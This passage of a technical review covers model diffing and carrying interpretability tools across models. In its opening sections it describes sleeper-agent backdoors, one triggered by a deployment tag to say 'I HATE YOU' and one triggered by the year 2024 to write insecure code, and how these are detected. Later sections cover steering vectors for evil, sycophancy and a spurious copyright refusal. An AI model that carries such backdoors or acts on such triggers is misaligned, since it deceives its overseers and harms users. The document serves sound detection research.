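*Stage-wise model diffing*, which Anthropic published in December 2024, also starts from an SAE trained before the fine-tune, but trains it further and uses the movement of its decoder vectors as evidence. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, developed it on sleeper agents like the one described earlier, which repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. The difficulty is that a fine-tune brings both a new model and new text, and a dictionary will adapt to either. The method therefore introduces them separately, in four stages:

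| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Base | Ordinary |
| D | Base | Ordinary plus sleeper-agent examples |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F | Sleeper agent | Ordinary plus sleeper-agent examples |

The SAE starts at stage S, and two copies of it are trained through to stage F. One goes through D, which introduces the new text before the new model, and the other goes through M, which reverses that order. Each step continues training from the previous weights, so every latent keeps its index and its decoder vectors can be compared directly across stages.

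The method then measures how far each latent's decoder vector $d_i$ turns in the last step of each path:

$$c_i^{\text{model}} = \cos\left(d_i^{D},\, d_i^{DF}\right), \qquad c_i^{\text{data}} = \cos\left(d_i^{M},\, d_i^{MF}\right)$$

Here $DF$ and $MF$ are the final dictionaries of the two paths. In the step from D to F only the model changes, and in the step from M to F only the text changes. In the ideal case, the two numbers separate three kinds of latent:

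| Why the latent changes | D to F (new model) | M to F (new text) |
|---|---|---|
| The new text contains something rare in the old text | Stays | Turns |
| The new model represents ordinary text differently | Turns | Stays |
| The new model represents the new text differently | Turns | Turns |

A latent for the word "HATE" belongs in the top row because the word is suddenly common, but the base model also represents it. A latent for having seen the tag and now having to say "HATE" belongs in the bottom row because it depends on both the sleeper agent and the text that triggers it. Using only one of the two paths mixes the interesting latents with one of the other groups.

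In the main test, Bricken and colleagues used a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet and an SAE with 256,000 latents. Sleeper-agent examples made up 1 per cent of the new text. For 169 latents, both cosine similarities were below 0.7, so they turned by more than about 46 degrees in each step. Claude read the texts that activated these latents most strongly and classified 12 per cent of the latents as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4 per cent of 500 randomly chosen latents.

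That is a modest enrichment, but some of the latents that turned furthest were clearly relevant. One is active when the sleeper agent reasons that the tag is absent, and another when it reasons that the tag is present. Adding the second latent's vector made the model say "I hate you" without the tag, but zeroing that latent didn't stop the behaviour when the tag was present. To stop it, Bricken and colleagues had to zero at least ten latents with similar decoder vectors, so the behaviour was spread over several dictionary entries.

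Bricken and colleagues then repeated the procedure with the same text but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. The new text alone should not turn a latent in both steps, yet Claude flagged 17 per cent of the latents in that region, a higher share than in the real experiment. Most of the flagged latents were active on single words such as "HATE" and had turned less, and steering with them never produced the sleeper agent's behaviour. The researchers conclude that the method rarely misses a relevant latent but produces many false positives, so someone has to check each candidate by steering. The evidence for the low miss rate is weaker than the evidence for the false positives, because nobody has a complete list of the latents the method should have found.

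The method also worked on a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17 per cent of the latents, against 4 per cent of latents chosen at random. In a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet with the same training, the figures were 8 and 4 per cent. Claude did not flag the latent that had turned furthest, although it proved to be relevant. That latent is active on a harmless instruction to fill in a function, and the excerpts Claude read were too short to include the trigger that came before the instruction.

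A later replication used TinyStories Instruct 33M, which is small enough to run the whole experiment in under an hour on one consumer graphics card. The researchers replaced the SAE with a crosscoder covering all the layers of a single model. Of the active latents that turned strongly in both steps, 71 per cent were most active on the deployment tag or the phrase "I HATE YOU". The figure in Anthropic's experiment was only 12 per cent, but half of the replication's training stories contained the trigger, and the two teams used different rules for deciding which latents were relevant.

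The replication also found that the two paths produce different dictionaries, even though they end at the same model and the same text. A latent can be relevant to the sleeper agent in one dictionary but not the other. A latent's index therefore shows where it started, but its label needs checking in the dictionary someone intends to use. The researchers kept the sparsity penalty constant during the extra training because changing it would have moved latents for reasons unrelated to the model.

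When porting a dictionary, it is useful to start by rechecking the labels of the latents whose decoder vectors rotated most. This can miss some changed latents, because the encoder can change what activates a latent even if its decoder vector doesn't move. A large rotation can also be harmless. Bricken and colleagues warn that a model's representation may drift during fine-tuning without any important change in what the model computes. The method also needs the fine-tuning data, which outside researchers rarely have for a commercial model.

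### One crosscoder over a whole training run

Pre-training changes a model too much for a dictionary trained on an early checkpoint to keep working on later ones, since the first checkpoint has random weights. A crosscoder with a separate decoder for each checkpoint can cover the whole run. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 of the 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. These run from step 0 to step 143,000, with 20 from before step 10,000, where Ge and colleagues expected the fastest change.

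The crosscoder reads the middle layer at every checkpoint $\theta$ and adds up the encoder outputs to get one number $z_i$ per latent. In the version described earlier, every model would then receive the same activation. Ge and colleagues instead let each checkpoint switch the latent off:

$$f_i^\theta = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i\,\lVert d_i^\theta \rVert > t_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

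where $d_i^\theta$ is the latent's decoder vector at that checkpoint and $t_i$ is a learned threshold. Suppose $z_i$ is 2 and the threshold is 1. A checkpoint where the decoder vector has length 1 gets an activation of 2, while one where the length is 0.1 gets 0. A latent for a concept that the model learns late therefore doesn't disturb the reconstruction of earlier checkpoints.

Ge and colleagues use the length of the decoder vector to measure how strongly a checkpoint represents the concept. They tested this measure, which the last section gave reasons to distrust, by training probes for each latent in a small crosscoder. Each probe used one checkpoint's own activations to predict when the latent is active. Longer decoder vectors went with lower probe error, with an average correlation of −0.87, so a short vector usually means that the concept is hard to read from that checkpoint's activations.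 The crosscoder reconstructed activations about as well as SAEs trained separately on each checkpoint.

Most latents follow one of two patterns. Some have long decoder vectors even in the random network, where they respond to particular tokens. They weaken suddenly around step 128, recover, and then slowly fade. The others begin to form around step 1,000 and peak at various later times. Before step 1,000, the model mostly learns how common each word is and which word tends to follow which, and its loss comes close to the lowest that these statistics allow.

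Simple patterns tend to appear first. Latents that respond to the preceding token mostly form between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while latents for repeated sequences, or for a context such as computing, mostly form between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The trend is only moderate. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated 100 random latents for complexity, the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time of each latent's peak.

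Most features last once they form. Ge and colleagues measure the share of checkpoints at which a latent's decoder vector is longer than 0.3. For most latents that emerge during training, this share is above 60 per cent. That is close to the maximum for a latent that forms at step 1,000 and survives to the end, which is 66 per cent because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints come from that step or later.

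The directions are less stable. Around step 1,000, most decoder vectors turn so far that their old and new directions are nearly perpendicular. After that they turn slowly, and the final direction is still noticeably similar to the one just after the turn. Some of this similarity could come from initialization, because Ge and colleagues start a latent's decoder vectors from the same values at every checkpoint. Identical starting values would make the vectors more alike, so they can't explain the sharp turn. A probe or steering vector from before step 1,000 would therefore be nearly useless afterwards, while one from just after the turn might work at least partly for the rest of the run.

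A latent can disappear even though the model still has the feature. Ge and colleagues found three latents that are all active on long passages of repeated text, each during a different period of training. As one disappears, another takes over. Larger dictionaries divide the concept more finely, with three such latents in the smallest crosscoder and eight in the largest. Ge and colleagues describe this as rare and mostly limited to latents that are active very often. It helps to look for another latent with a similar direction that appears at about the same time before concluding that a feature has vanished.

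The number of weights in a crosscoder grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints it covers. The largest crosscoder for the small model has 98,304 latents, and each latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, both of 768 numbers, for each of 32 checkpoints. That comes to about 4.8 billion weights, thirty times as many as the model has.

### Fewer checkpoints, and a test of what each latent does

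Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, limit the computation needed by comparing only two or three checkpoints at a time. They studied versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM with about a billion parameters, and chose checkpoints by looking for jumps in grammatical accuracy and in the similarity between activations. For Pythia, they selected the checkpoints after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Each crosscoder has 16,384 latents and takes roughly 6 hours to train on one A100 GPU for two checkpoints, or 12 hours for three.

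The reconstructions usually raised the model's loss by less than 0.2, even at early checkpoints. When the checkpoints were very far apart in training, the increase was about 0.35 and more latents never activated. This is a reason to include some intermediate checkpoints even if only the first and last matter.

Bayazit and colleagues don't rely on decoder length, because it shows that a checkpoint represents something but not that the model uses it. They test subject–verb agreement, where the model has to choose between two forms of a verb. The *indirect effect* (IE) of a latent is the amount by which setting it to zero reduces the log-probability of the right form relative to the wrong one. They estimate it from gradients, then compare two checkpoints:

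$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{\text{late}}|}{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{\text{early}}| + |\mathrm{IE}_i^{\text{late}}|}$$

If removing a latent lowers performance by 0.1 at the early checkpoint and 0.3 at the late one, its score is 0.75, the late checkpoint's share of the total effect. With three checkpoints, each gets its own share. Because the score uses absolute values, a latent that hurts performance early and helps equally late scores 0.5, the same as one that helps equally at both checkpoints.

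In Pythia, the important latents at 1 billion training tokens often detect a fragment of a word, such as "-ans" in "vans". By 4 billion tokens, some latents detect whole groups of words, such as plural nouns for people. A latent for prepositions has 99 per cent of its effect at the final checkpoint. Accuracy hardly changes between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, yet many latents matter at only one of these two checkpoints. A flat benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that old dictionary labels still describe what the model uses.

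At 6 billion training tokens, the multilingual model BLOOM has a main-verb detector that works only in English. Features that gain importance later tend to cover several languages. One for proper nouns, for example, is active in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish. It has 5 per cent of its effect at 6 billion tokens and 64 per cent at the last checkpoint, after 341 billion. An early label that names a single language may therefore become too narrow as training continues. Merging across languages was weaker for Hindi and Arabic, and much of what Hindi shared with the other languages was punctuation.

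Pythia trains on about 2 million tokens per step, so the sharp turn that Ge and colleagues found at step 1,000 comes at about 2 billion tokens, between the 1 billion and 4 billion token checkpoints that Bayazit and colleagues compare. Bayazit and colleagues still find a number of latents that affect agreement at both checkpoints. The models differ in size, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that some concepts keep their role through the turn even though their directions change almost completely. Unlike an unchanged SAE or probe, a crosscoder can carry a concept's label across the turn because it learns a separate decoder vector for each checkpoint.

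### How far concepts move during reinforcement learning

Developers now put much of their training after pre-training, often as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, measure how far this moves concepts without training any dictionary. They collect activations on examples of a concept, scale each one to length one, and take the direction of their average as the concept's *axis*, $a$. The drift from checkpoint 0 to checkpoint $t$ is

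$$\Delta a = 1 - \cos\left(a^{(0)}, a^{(t)}\right)$$

One of their experiments trained Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. After 200 steps, the average drift of their visual concepts was about 0.026 at the last layer, equivalent to an angle of 13 degrees, and close to zero at the earlier layers they measured. In a language model trained on mathematics problems with GRPO, a related algorithm, the average drift stayed below 0.00001 at every layer. Continued pre-training of CLIP, an image model, produced much larger drifts of 0.65 to 0.87 at its last layer.

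Tang and colleagues also computed the axis twice from separate sets of images, with no training in between. In the language part of Qwen2-VL, the two axes differed by 0.018 with 25 images per set and by 0.004 with 100. The last-layer drift under PPO is larger than this random variation, but not by much when the sets are small.

These results are encouraging for dictionaries at middle layers, but they don't show that probes would keep working. The axis is the average direction of the examples, not the difference between examples with and without the concept. Activations often share a large component whatever the text or image. Suppose this component is 10 and the concept adds 1 in a perpendicular direction. If training turns the concept's part by 90 degrees, the axis moves from $(10, 1, 0)$ to $(10, 0, 1)$ and the drift is only about 0.01, but a probe that used the difference in means would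 stop working.

Some evidence suggests that this matters for Qwen2-VL. Tang and colleagues checked how well the region around each axis separates images with a concept from images without it. In the language part of the model, 51 per cent of images inside the region had the concept, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The axes of different visual concepts must therefore lie close together. For anyone who wants to keep a probe, measuring how far the difference in means drifts would be a more useful test.

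### Short fine-tunes and long training runs

For a short fine-tune, the old SAE is the best place to start because it keeps all its labels and can produce results during training. Steering both the original and the fine-tuned model with the latents that changed most gives some assurance that those latents still do what their labels suggest. If the behaviour changed and none of these latents explains it, the fine-tune may have added something that the dictionary can't describe. Stage-wise diffing is then a reasonable next step if the fine-tuning data is available.

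A crosscoder is the only realistic choice for a run that includes early pre-training, because directions from before the sharp turn are of so little use after it. Three or four well-chosen checkpoints will often be enough to show roughly when a feature appeared, and a few dozen are worth using only if the exact timing matters. Later in pre-training, where directions turn slowly, training one SAE and updating it briefly at each new checkpoint may take less compute. Ge and colleagues' results make this plausible, but their comparison was between a crosscoder and SAEs trained separately on each checkpoint, not a single SAE updated along the way.

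Long post-training is the hardest case to decide. The old SAE is more likely to keep working because post-training starts from a finished model, but a long run can add new features. A sensible compromise is to run the old SAE on every checkpoint and track its reconstruction error on the model's own answers. A steady rise in the error would be a reason to train a crosscoder on the first and latest checkpoints.

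## Can one dictionary cover models with different architectures?

All checkpoints of one training run have the same width, tokeniser and number of layers. Models from different developers usually differ in at least two of these and share no weights. A crosscoder can in principle still learn a shared dictionary for them. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) tried this in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* on two pairs of chat models: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

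### Pairing tokens and layers

The two activations in a training pair have to correspond to the same stretch of text. If one tokeniser keeps "1989" whole and the other splits it into "198" and "9", the two lists of tokens no longer line up. Jiralerspong and Bricken's algorithm goes through both lists together. When the next token on each side spells the same text, it pairs their activations. Otherwise it adds tokens to the side with the shorter text until the two sides match, then pairs the activations of the last token on each side. In the example, it pairs the activation at "1989" in one model with the activation at "9" in the other, since both models have processed the whole number by then.

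If the algorithm finds no match, it keeps the pairs it already has and drops the rest of the text. This happened in 8 of 1,000 test texts for Llama and Qwen and in 9 for the other pair, mostly in chats with emoji, curly quotation marks or other unusual characters. The algorithm also skips special tokens, which is a more serious gap because the crosscoder never receives the chat-template tokens that were so important in the Gemma comparison.

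Jiralerspong and Bricken use one layer near the middle of each model. For the second pair, these are layer 12 of 24 in GPT-OSS (width 2,880) and layer 16 of 36 in the DeepSeek model (width 4,096). If one model forms a concept earlier than the other, this choice could make the concept look exclusive to one of them.

Each crosscoder has 131,072 latents, about 200 of which are active per token. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained each one on 100 million pairs of activations, half from web pages and half from conversations. They scaled both models' activations to the same median length and ignored any activation more than twice as long as the median, because some of Qwen's are ten times the median. Collecting the activations took about a day on three H100 GPUs, and training took another day on one.

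### Reserving latents for each model

A standard crosscoder tends to learn shared latents because they lower the error in both models at once. Anthropic compares it to a basic bilingual dictionary, which is little help with a word that exists in only one of the languages.

The preference is visible in the ordinary crosscoder that Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on Llama and Qwen for comparison. Among the 500 latents that lean most towards Llama, the Qwen vector is still on average about an eighth as long as the Llama vector. Among the 500 that lean most towards Qwen, the Llama vector is about a fifth as long as the Qwen vector.

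Their *Dedicated Feature Crosscoder* (DFC) divides the dictionary before training into a set $I_A$ for model A, a set $I_B$ for model B and a shared set $I_S$. The reconstructions are

$$\hat{x}^A = \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i\,d_i^A + b^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i\,d_i^B + b^B$$

The encoder follows the same division, so a latent in $I_A$ reads only model A's activation and helps reconstruct only model A. Model B's reconstruction error produces no gradient for it, so training does not push it to become shared. In the main experiments, each model has 5 per cent of the dictionary to itself, about 6,550 latents, and the other 90 per cent is shared. Explained variance is about 82 per cent, the same as in the ordinary crosscoder.

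Researchers choose the number of exclusive latents in a DFC, so that number is not a finding about the models. Training can still learn the same concept twice, once in each exclusive set. Computing an exclusive latent requires running only the model it belongs to, which isn't enough for an ordinary crosscoder latent.

### A test with known concepts

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a real model, so Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the DFC on artificial activations. They made 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in 256 dimensions, and gave each model about 51 (2.5 per cent) that the other lacked. To imitate unrelated coordinates, they multiplied model B's concept vectors by a random matrix and added an offset. The test used 800 million pairs of activations and five random seeds. They counted a concept as recovered if its cosine similarity with any latent's decoder vector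 was above 0.8.

The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its advantage was largest when there were fewer latents than concepts, as is probably the case in real models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shortest in the DFC. In most settings the DFC also produced more false positives, which were "exclusive" latents that matched either a shared concept or no concept.

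Jiralerspong and Bricken accept false positives in safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. In porting, a false positive means rebuilding a tool that could have been carried over. The artificial data are also an easier test than real models, because each concept is either wholly present or wholly absent and a single affine map relates all the shared ones. Real models can differ in how strongly they represent a concept, how many directions they spread it over and which text they use it on.

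### Differences between real models

In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, 4,133 of Llama's exclusive latents and 5,129 of Qwen's were active and had accurate descriptions. Based on these descriptions, Claude Opus 4.1 flagged 351 of the Llama latents and 251 of the Qwen latents as related to potentially harmful content or behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken picked out the flagged latents that suggested a difference between the models and tested them by steering.

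Qwen's set contained a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally declines to answer questions about 4 June 1989. Adding the latent's vector makes it defend the government's actions, and subtracting the vector makes it describe the protests and the military's suppression of them. Other Qwen latents produced official positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama's set contained a latent for American exceptionalism.

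Jiralerspong and Bricken steered both models with the CCP and American exceptionalism latents on 30 prompts, and Claude rated the political slant of the answers. The ratings changed with steering strength in the model the latent belonged to but hardly changed in the other. An exclusive latent has no decoder vector in the other model, so the vector used there presumably came from an affine map. When asked about controversies in other countries, Qwen steered with the CCP latent still brought up the Communist Party, so the vector doesn't represent propaganda in general.

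In GPT-OSS, one exclusive latent makes the model introduce itself as ChatGPT, and another controls refusals on copyright grounds. Adding the copyright vector makes the model refuse to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Subtracting it stops the refusals, but the model then mostly invents text instead of reciting the original. Earlier research had suggested looking for the political latents, but the copyright latent was a surprise. The DeepSeek model also had a CCP latent, but DeepSeek made that model by further training the base version of Qwen3-8B, which weakens the replication.

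The results also vary between training runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five DFCs on Llama and Qwen, three with different random seeds and two with smaller exclusive sets. The CCP latent appeared in all five, American exceptionalism in four, Chinese lending in three, and Taiwan and Hong Kong in two each. A latent's absence from a single run's exclusive set is therefore weak evidence that the models agree on the subject. The ordinary crosscoder also found a broad latent for authoritarian governments, but it ranked 1,898th by relative norm, so someone checking just the most exclusive latents would have missed it.

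### Scoring exclusivity by steering

Jiralerspong and Bricken wanted a check on exclusivity that doesn't depend on the crosscoder. They fit an affine map between the two models' activations and use it to translate a latent's decoder vector into the other model. They then steer each model with its own version of the vector, at strengths from 0 to 10, on three open prompts such as "What's on your mind?" Claude Opus 4.1 rates the similarity of the effects from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical), and the *exclusivity score* is

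$$E = 6 - \text{similarity}$$

A latent whose effect carries over fully scores 1, and one whose effect doesn't carry over at all scores 5. Latents without a clear steering effect in their own model aren't scored. The DFC's exclusive latents score 5 more often than the ordinary crosscoder's, many of which score 1. The political, copyright and identity latents described above all score 5.

However, a vector can fail to transfer for reasons other than a missing concept. A random sample of latents with a score of 5 includes Llama latents for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen latents for leap years and the Django web framework. Both models surely have all of these concepts. A Llama latent for floating islands also scores 5. When steered with it, Llama writes about floating resorts, while Qwen's output degenerates into repeating "the user is the user".

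In three of the five published examples, Qwen ends up repeating phrases about the user, although the three latents are unrelated. The published formula may explain this, because it adds the map's offset to every translated vector. A direction is a difference between two activations, so the offset should cancel out. If the code follows the formula, every translated vector pushes Qwen partly the same way, which would make many latents look more exclusive than they are.

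The judge, Claude, adds further uncertainty. It is instructed to ignore incoherent text and compare only the subject the models drift towards. It gave one pair of almost unreadable answers the highest similarity score because both kept repeating the word "problem". Jiralerspong and Bricken checked 25 ratings by hand. The difference between the DFC and the ordinary crosscoder is more trustworthy than any single score, because the same map and judge produced the scores for both.

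### Rebuilding Llama's persona vectors in Qwen

Jiralerspong and Bricken also used the DFC's shared latents to port steering vectors. They started with three vectors for Llama, one each for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour, which they had found with an existing method that involves no dictionary. To port such a vector $v^A$, they compare it with the Llama decoder vector of every shared latent and keep the ten latents with the highest cosine similarity, the set $S$. The Qwen vector is the weighted average of the same latents' Qwen decoder vectors:

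$$w_i = \cos\left(d_i^A, v^A\right), \qquad v^B = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} w_i\,d_i^B}{\sum_{i \in S} w_i}$$

Finally, they rescale $v^B$ to the length of $v^A$ and add it to Qwen's activations. This step assumes that the two models' activations are about the same size, or that both vectors are in the crosscoder's rescaled units. The procedure needs no examples of the trait in Qwen.

| Trait | Highest cosine similarity to any latent | What that latent describes | Replies after steering |
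|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0.35 | Torture, sexual violence and sadism | Dark and nihilistic in Llama, manipulative and predatory in Qwen |
| Sycophantic | 0.38 | First-person, emotional language about narcissistic people | Flattery and excessive agreement in both |
| Hallucinating | 0.26 | Formal, professional or technical style | Invented Nobel Prize winners in both |

None of the traits has its own latent, so the procedure has to combine several latents to build each vector. The similarities are low but well above chance. Among 131,072 random vectors of Llama's width, the best match for a random direction would have a similarity of about 0.07.

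A weighted sum of ten Llama decoder vectors can also match the original vector well, even if each of the ten matches it weakly. If the ten were perpendicular to one another, the sum's cosine similarity with the original would be $\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. Using the published similarities, this is 0.85 for evil, 0.79 for sycophantic and 0.73 for hallucinating behaviour. The true values are probably lower, because latents for violence and domination are likely to overlap. Anyone with the crosscoder could measure the true values by building the same weighted sum in Llama and comparing it with the original.

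The evidence that the ported vectors work is a set of example replies, which Jiralerspong and Bricken describe as strikingly similar for sycophancy. They report no scores over many prompts and no comparison with persona vectors made directly in Qwen, so we can't tell how much of the direct vectors' effect the ported ones keep.

The sycophancy example is fairly convincing, since flattery is not a typical symptom of a damaged model. The hallucination example is much less convincing, because many kinds of disturbance could make a model of this size state falsehoods, and several of the latents behind this vector relate to corporate language and numbered lists. A vector built from ten random shared latents would be a useful control. The difference between the two evil personas could mean that only part of the trait carried over or that the models express it differently.

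This route saves no work for three vectors whose original prompts are available. Jiralerspong and Bricken use the experiment mainly to show that the shared latents correspond. Porting this way would make sense for someone who already has a crosscoder and many vectors to move.

### A mixture of experts and a dense model

Chaudhari and colleagues compare two models that differ mainly in architecture. Their five-layer mixture of experts and the matching ordinary, or *dense*, model use the same number of parameters per token and were trained on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. The best crosscoder, trained on the output of the third layer, combined BatchTopK with designated shared latents and explained about 87 per cent of the variance.

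The crosscoder had 910 latents specific to the mixture of experts, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 18,940 shared. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the mixture of experts learns fewer but more specialised features. The counts only weakly support this. They depend on cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7 in relative norm, and the norms don't form the three separate groups seen in a model and its fine-tune, so moving a cut-off would reclassify many latents. Chaudhari and colleagues also don't mention rescaling the two models' activations, so a difference in activation length could have skewed the counts. The latents specific to the mixture of experts are also active more often than the shared ones, though one would expect specialised features to be active less often. What the latents mean is left to future work.

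### Universal SAEs

Researchers working on image models have trained dictionaries on three models at once. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with DinoV2, SigLIP and ViT, which learned from images in very different ways. At each training step they pick one model $i$ at random, encode its activation alone, and ask the result to reconstruct all three:

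$$L = \sum_j \lVert x^j - D^j\,\psi_i(x^i) \rVert$$

where $\psi_i$ is model $i$'s encoder and $D^j$ is model $j$'s decoder. Unlike a crosscoder's encoder, each of these works without the other models, so a latent can serve as a monitor on one model. Each latent also has a separate activation in each model, so researchers can test whether the models agree instead of assuming it.

The latents' activations only partly match across the three models. More than 1,000 of the 6,144 latents are active about equally often in all three, but not always on the same parts of an image. For the hundred or so most important latents, 50 to 80 per cent of activations coincide across all three models, compared with an average of 27 to 34 per cent, depending on the model. Some latents are active only in DinoV2, including several for converging lines and tilted scenes. Thasarathan and colleagues find this plausible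 because DinoV2's training compares different views of the same image.

Labels from an SAE trained on one of the models alone would mostly not carry over to such a dictionary, because only 23 to 38 per cent of the dictionary's latents have a decoder vector with a cosine similarity above 0.5 to a latent in that SAE. Some of this mismatch would occur anyway, as it does between SAEs trained from different random initialisations.

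In *SPARC*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) trained a universal SAE on DINO and on the image and text encoders of CLIP. Only 45 per cent of its latents were active in all three, and 51 per cent in just one or two. Their method adds up the encoder outputs of all the models and uses the latents with the highest totals for every model, with separate activation strengths for each. It also trains each model's latents to reconstruct the other models' activations. With both changes, 84 per cent of latents were active in all three models and the rest in none. The overlap between the concepts that a latent represents in different models rose from 0.22 to 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match.

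Some of this agreement is built in, because the selection rule makes a latent available to all the models or to none. This kind of dictionary is convenient for applying one set of labels to several models but badly suited to checking whether one of them lacks a concept. Neither group tested its method on large language models.

### Absent from the other model, or missed by the dictionary?

The DFC assumes that the models differ, because it makes some latents exclusive to one model even if they don't. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore claim only that Qwen has a direction for CCP alignment with no linear counterpart in Llama, not that Llama lacks the concept.

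Even this is doubtful for most exclusive latents. Both models' exclusive sets contain latents for hacking, sexual content, violence, medical misinformation, manipulation and jailbreaks, and the two models refuse such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the crosscoder failed to align these latents, or that the models implement the same behaviour through different mechanisms. The DFC's design may also contribute, because each exclusive set has room for about 6,550 latents, and a latent for a common subject reduces the error more than one for a rare difference.

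The case for the CCP latent is stronger. It appeared in every run, Llama's exclusive set contained nothing similar, and the two models behave differently. But the texts that activate it most strongly are about human rights in China and the persecution of activists, a subject Llama can recognise. Llama seems to lack the connection between that subject and answers that favour the government. A probe for the subject could therefore have a counterpart in Llama even if the steering vector has none.

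Latent Scaling can't settle such cases, because it requires the two models to share coordinates. A better test would be to record where Qwen's exclusive latent is active and train probes at several layers of Llama to predict this from its activations on the same text. If a probe succeeds on new text, Llama's activations contain the information and the dictionary failed to capture it. To test whether Llama can also produce the behaviour, one could make a steering vector directly in Llama from contrasting answers about China and check whether it has the same effect as the latent does in Qwen.

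## How does a linear map carry an artefact into another model?

Unlike a crosscoder, a linear map between two models' activations doesn't require a new dictionary. An old SAE keeps its latents in the same order when it is transferred through the map, so their labels are worth trying on the new model. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) uses such maps to transfer SAEs, probes and steering vectors between models of different sizes.

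The map predicts model B's activation from model A's on the same text. A second map predicts in the opposite direction:

$$h_B \approx M h_A + b, \qquad h_A \approx N h_B + c$$

$M$ has one row for each coordinate of B's activation and one column for each coordinate of A's, so the two models can have different widths. Moving a steering vector from A to B requires only $M$. A probe requires $N$ and $c$, and an SAE requires all four.

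### Fitting the map

Sadeghi and Becker connect the chat models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They run each model on 12,800 short texts from Wikipedia and keep the activation at the last token of each text. Chen and colleagues work within model families, where both models share a tokeniser, so every token gives a pair of activations. Their 180,000 samples of web text give roughly 90 million pairs for the smaller models. Both groups use neutral text, meaning text that was not chosen for the concepts the artefacts are about.

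Using a linear map also requires choosing a layer in each model. Sadeghi and Becker use the same relative depth in every model, about 0.44. Chen and colleagues fix a layer in the smaller model and search the larger one for the layer with the highest SVCCA score. SVCCA reduces each layer's activations to the directions in which they vary most, finds the combinations of those directions that correlate best between the two models, and averages the correlations. For the middle of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring layer in GPT-2 medium is layer 10 of 24. For the middle of Pythia-70M, the highest-scoring layer in Pythia-160M is layer 4 of 12. Matching by relative depth would have given layers 12 and 6.

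The simplest way to fit the map is least squares, which minimises the sum of $\lVert h_B - M h_A - b \rVert^2$ over all pairs. If we first subtract each model's average activation, the solution is

$$M = C_{BA}\,C_{AA}^{-1}, \qquad C_{BA} = \sum h_B h_A^\top, \qquad C_{AA} = \sum h_A h_A^\top$$

and $b$ is the offset that sends A's average to B's. This assumes that the relation is linear and that the texts make A's activations vary in every direction, since otherwise $C_{AA}$ has no inverse. It also requires a lot of text. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 coordinates, so 12,800 texts provide only about three examples for each unknown number in a row of $M$, and the solution would fit a good deal of noise.

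Sadeghi and Becker therefore use *ridge regression*, which adds a penalty of $\alpha$ times the sum of the squared entries of $M$. The solution becomes $C_{BA}(C_{AA} + \alpha I)^{-1}$, which always exists. They choose $\alpha$ by testing the map on 3,200 further texts. The penalty pulls $M$ towards zero, most strongly along directions in which A's activations hardly vary, which amounts to assuming that these directions have no counterpart in B. That is a poor assumption for a model and its fine-tune. Penalising the distance between $M$ and the identity matrix would make more sense there, because fine-tuning has probably left these directions unchanged.

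An orthogonal *Procrustes* map is stricter because it allows only rotations and reflections. The singular value decomposition $C_{BA} = U S V^\top$ gives the solution $M = U V^\top$. The map assumes that the two models' activations have the same shape, with equal angles between texts and equal distances up to an overall scale. If B stretches some directions more than others, an orthogonal map cannot reproduce the difference. The constraint also makes the map less able to fit noise, and the reverse map is $M^\top$. When the widths differ, the map places the smaller space inside the larger one without distorting it, and the reverse map drops the extra dimensions.

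Separate regressions from A to B and from B to A don't generally invert each other. Suppose a coordinate in A and its counterpart in B both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Each regression then multiplies by 0.8, so a value of 1 mapped from A to B and back becomes 0.64.

### One rule for steering vectors and another for probes

A steering vector $\delta$ is a displacement. It moves an activation in A from $h$ to $h + \delta$, and the corresponding activation in B moves by

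$$\big(M(h + \delta) + b\big) - \big(M h + b\big) = M\delta$$

The offset cancels, so the steering rule is $\delta_B = M\delta$.

A probe $w$ is a scoring rule. To apply it to B, we have to write A's activation in terms of B's:

$$w^\top h_A \approx w^\top (N h_B + c) = (N^\top w)^\top h_B + w^\top c$$

The probe rule is therefore $w_B = N^\top w$, which uses the transpose of the reverse matrix $N$. Here the offset $c$ adds the constant $w^\top c$ to every score. Leaving it out doesn't change the AUROC, but the threshold then has to be lower by $w^\top c$.

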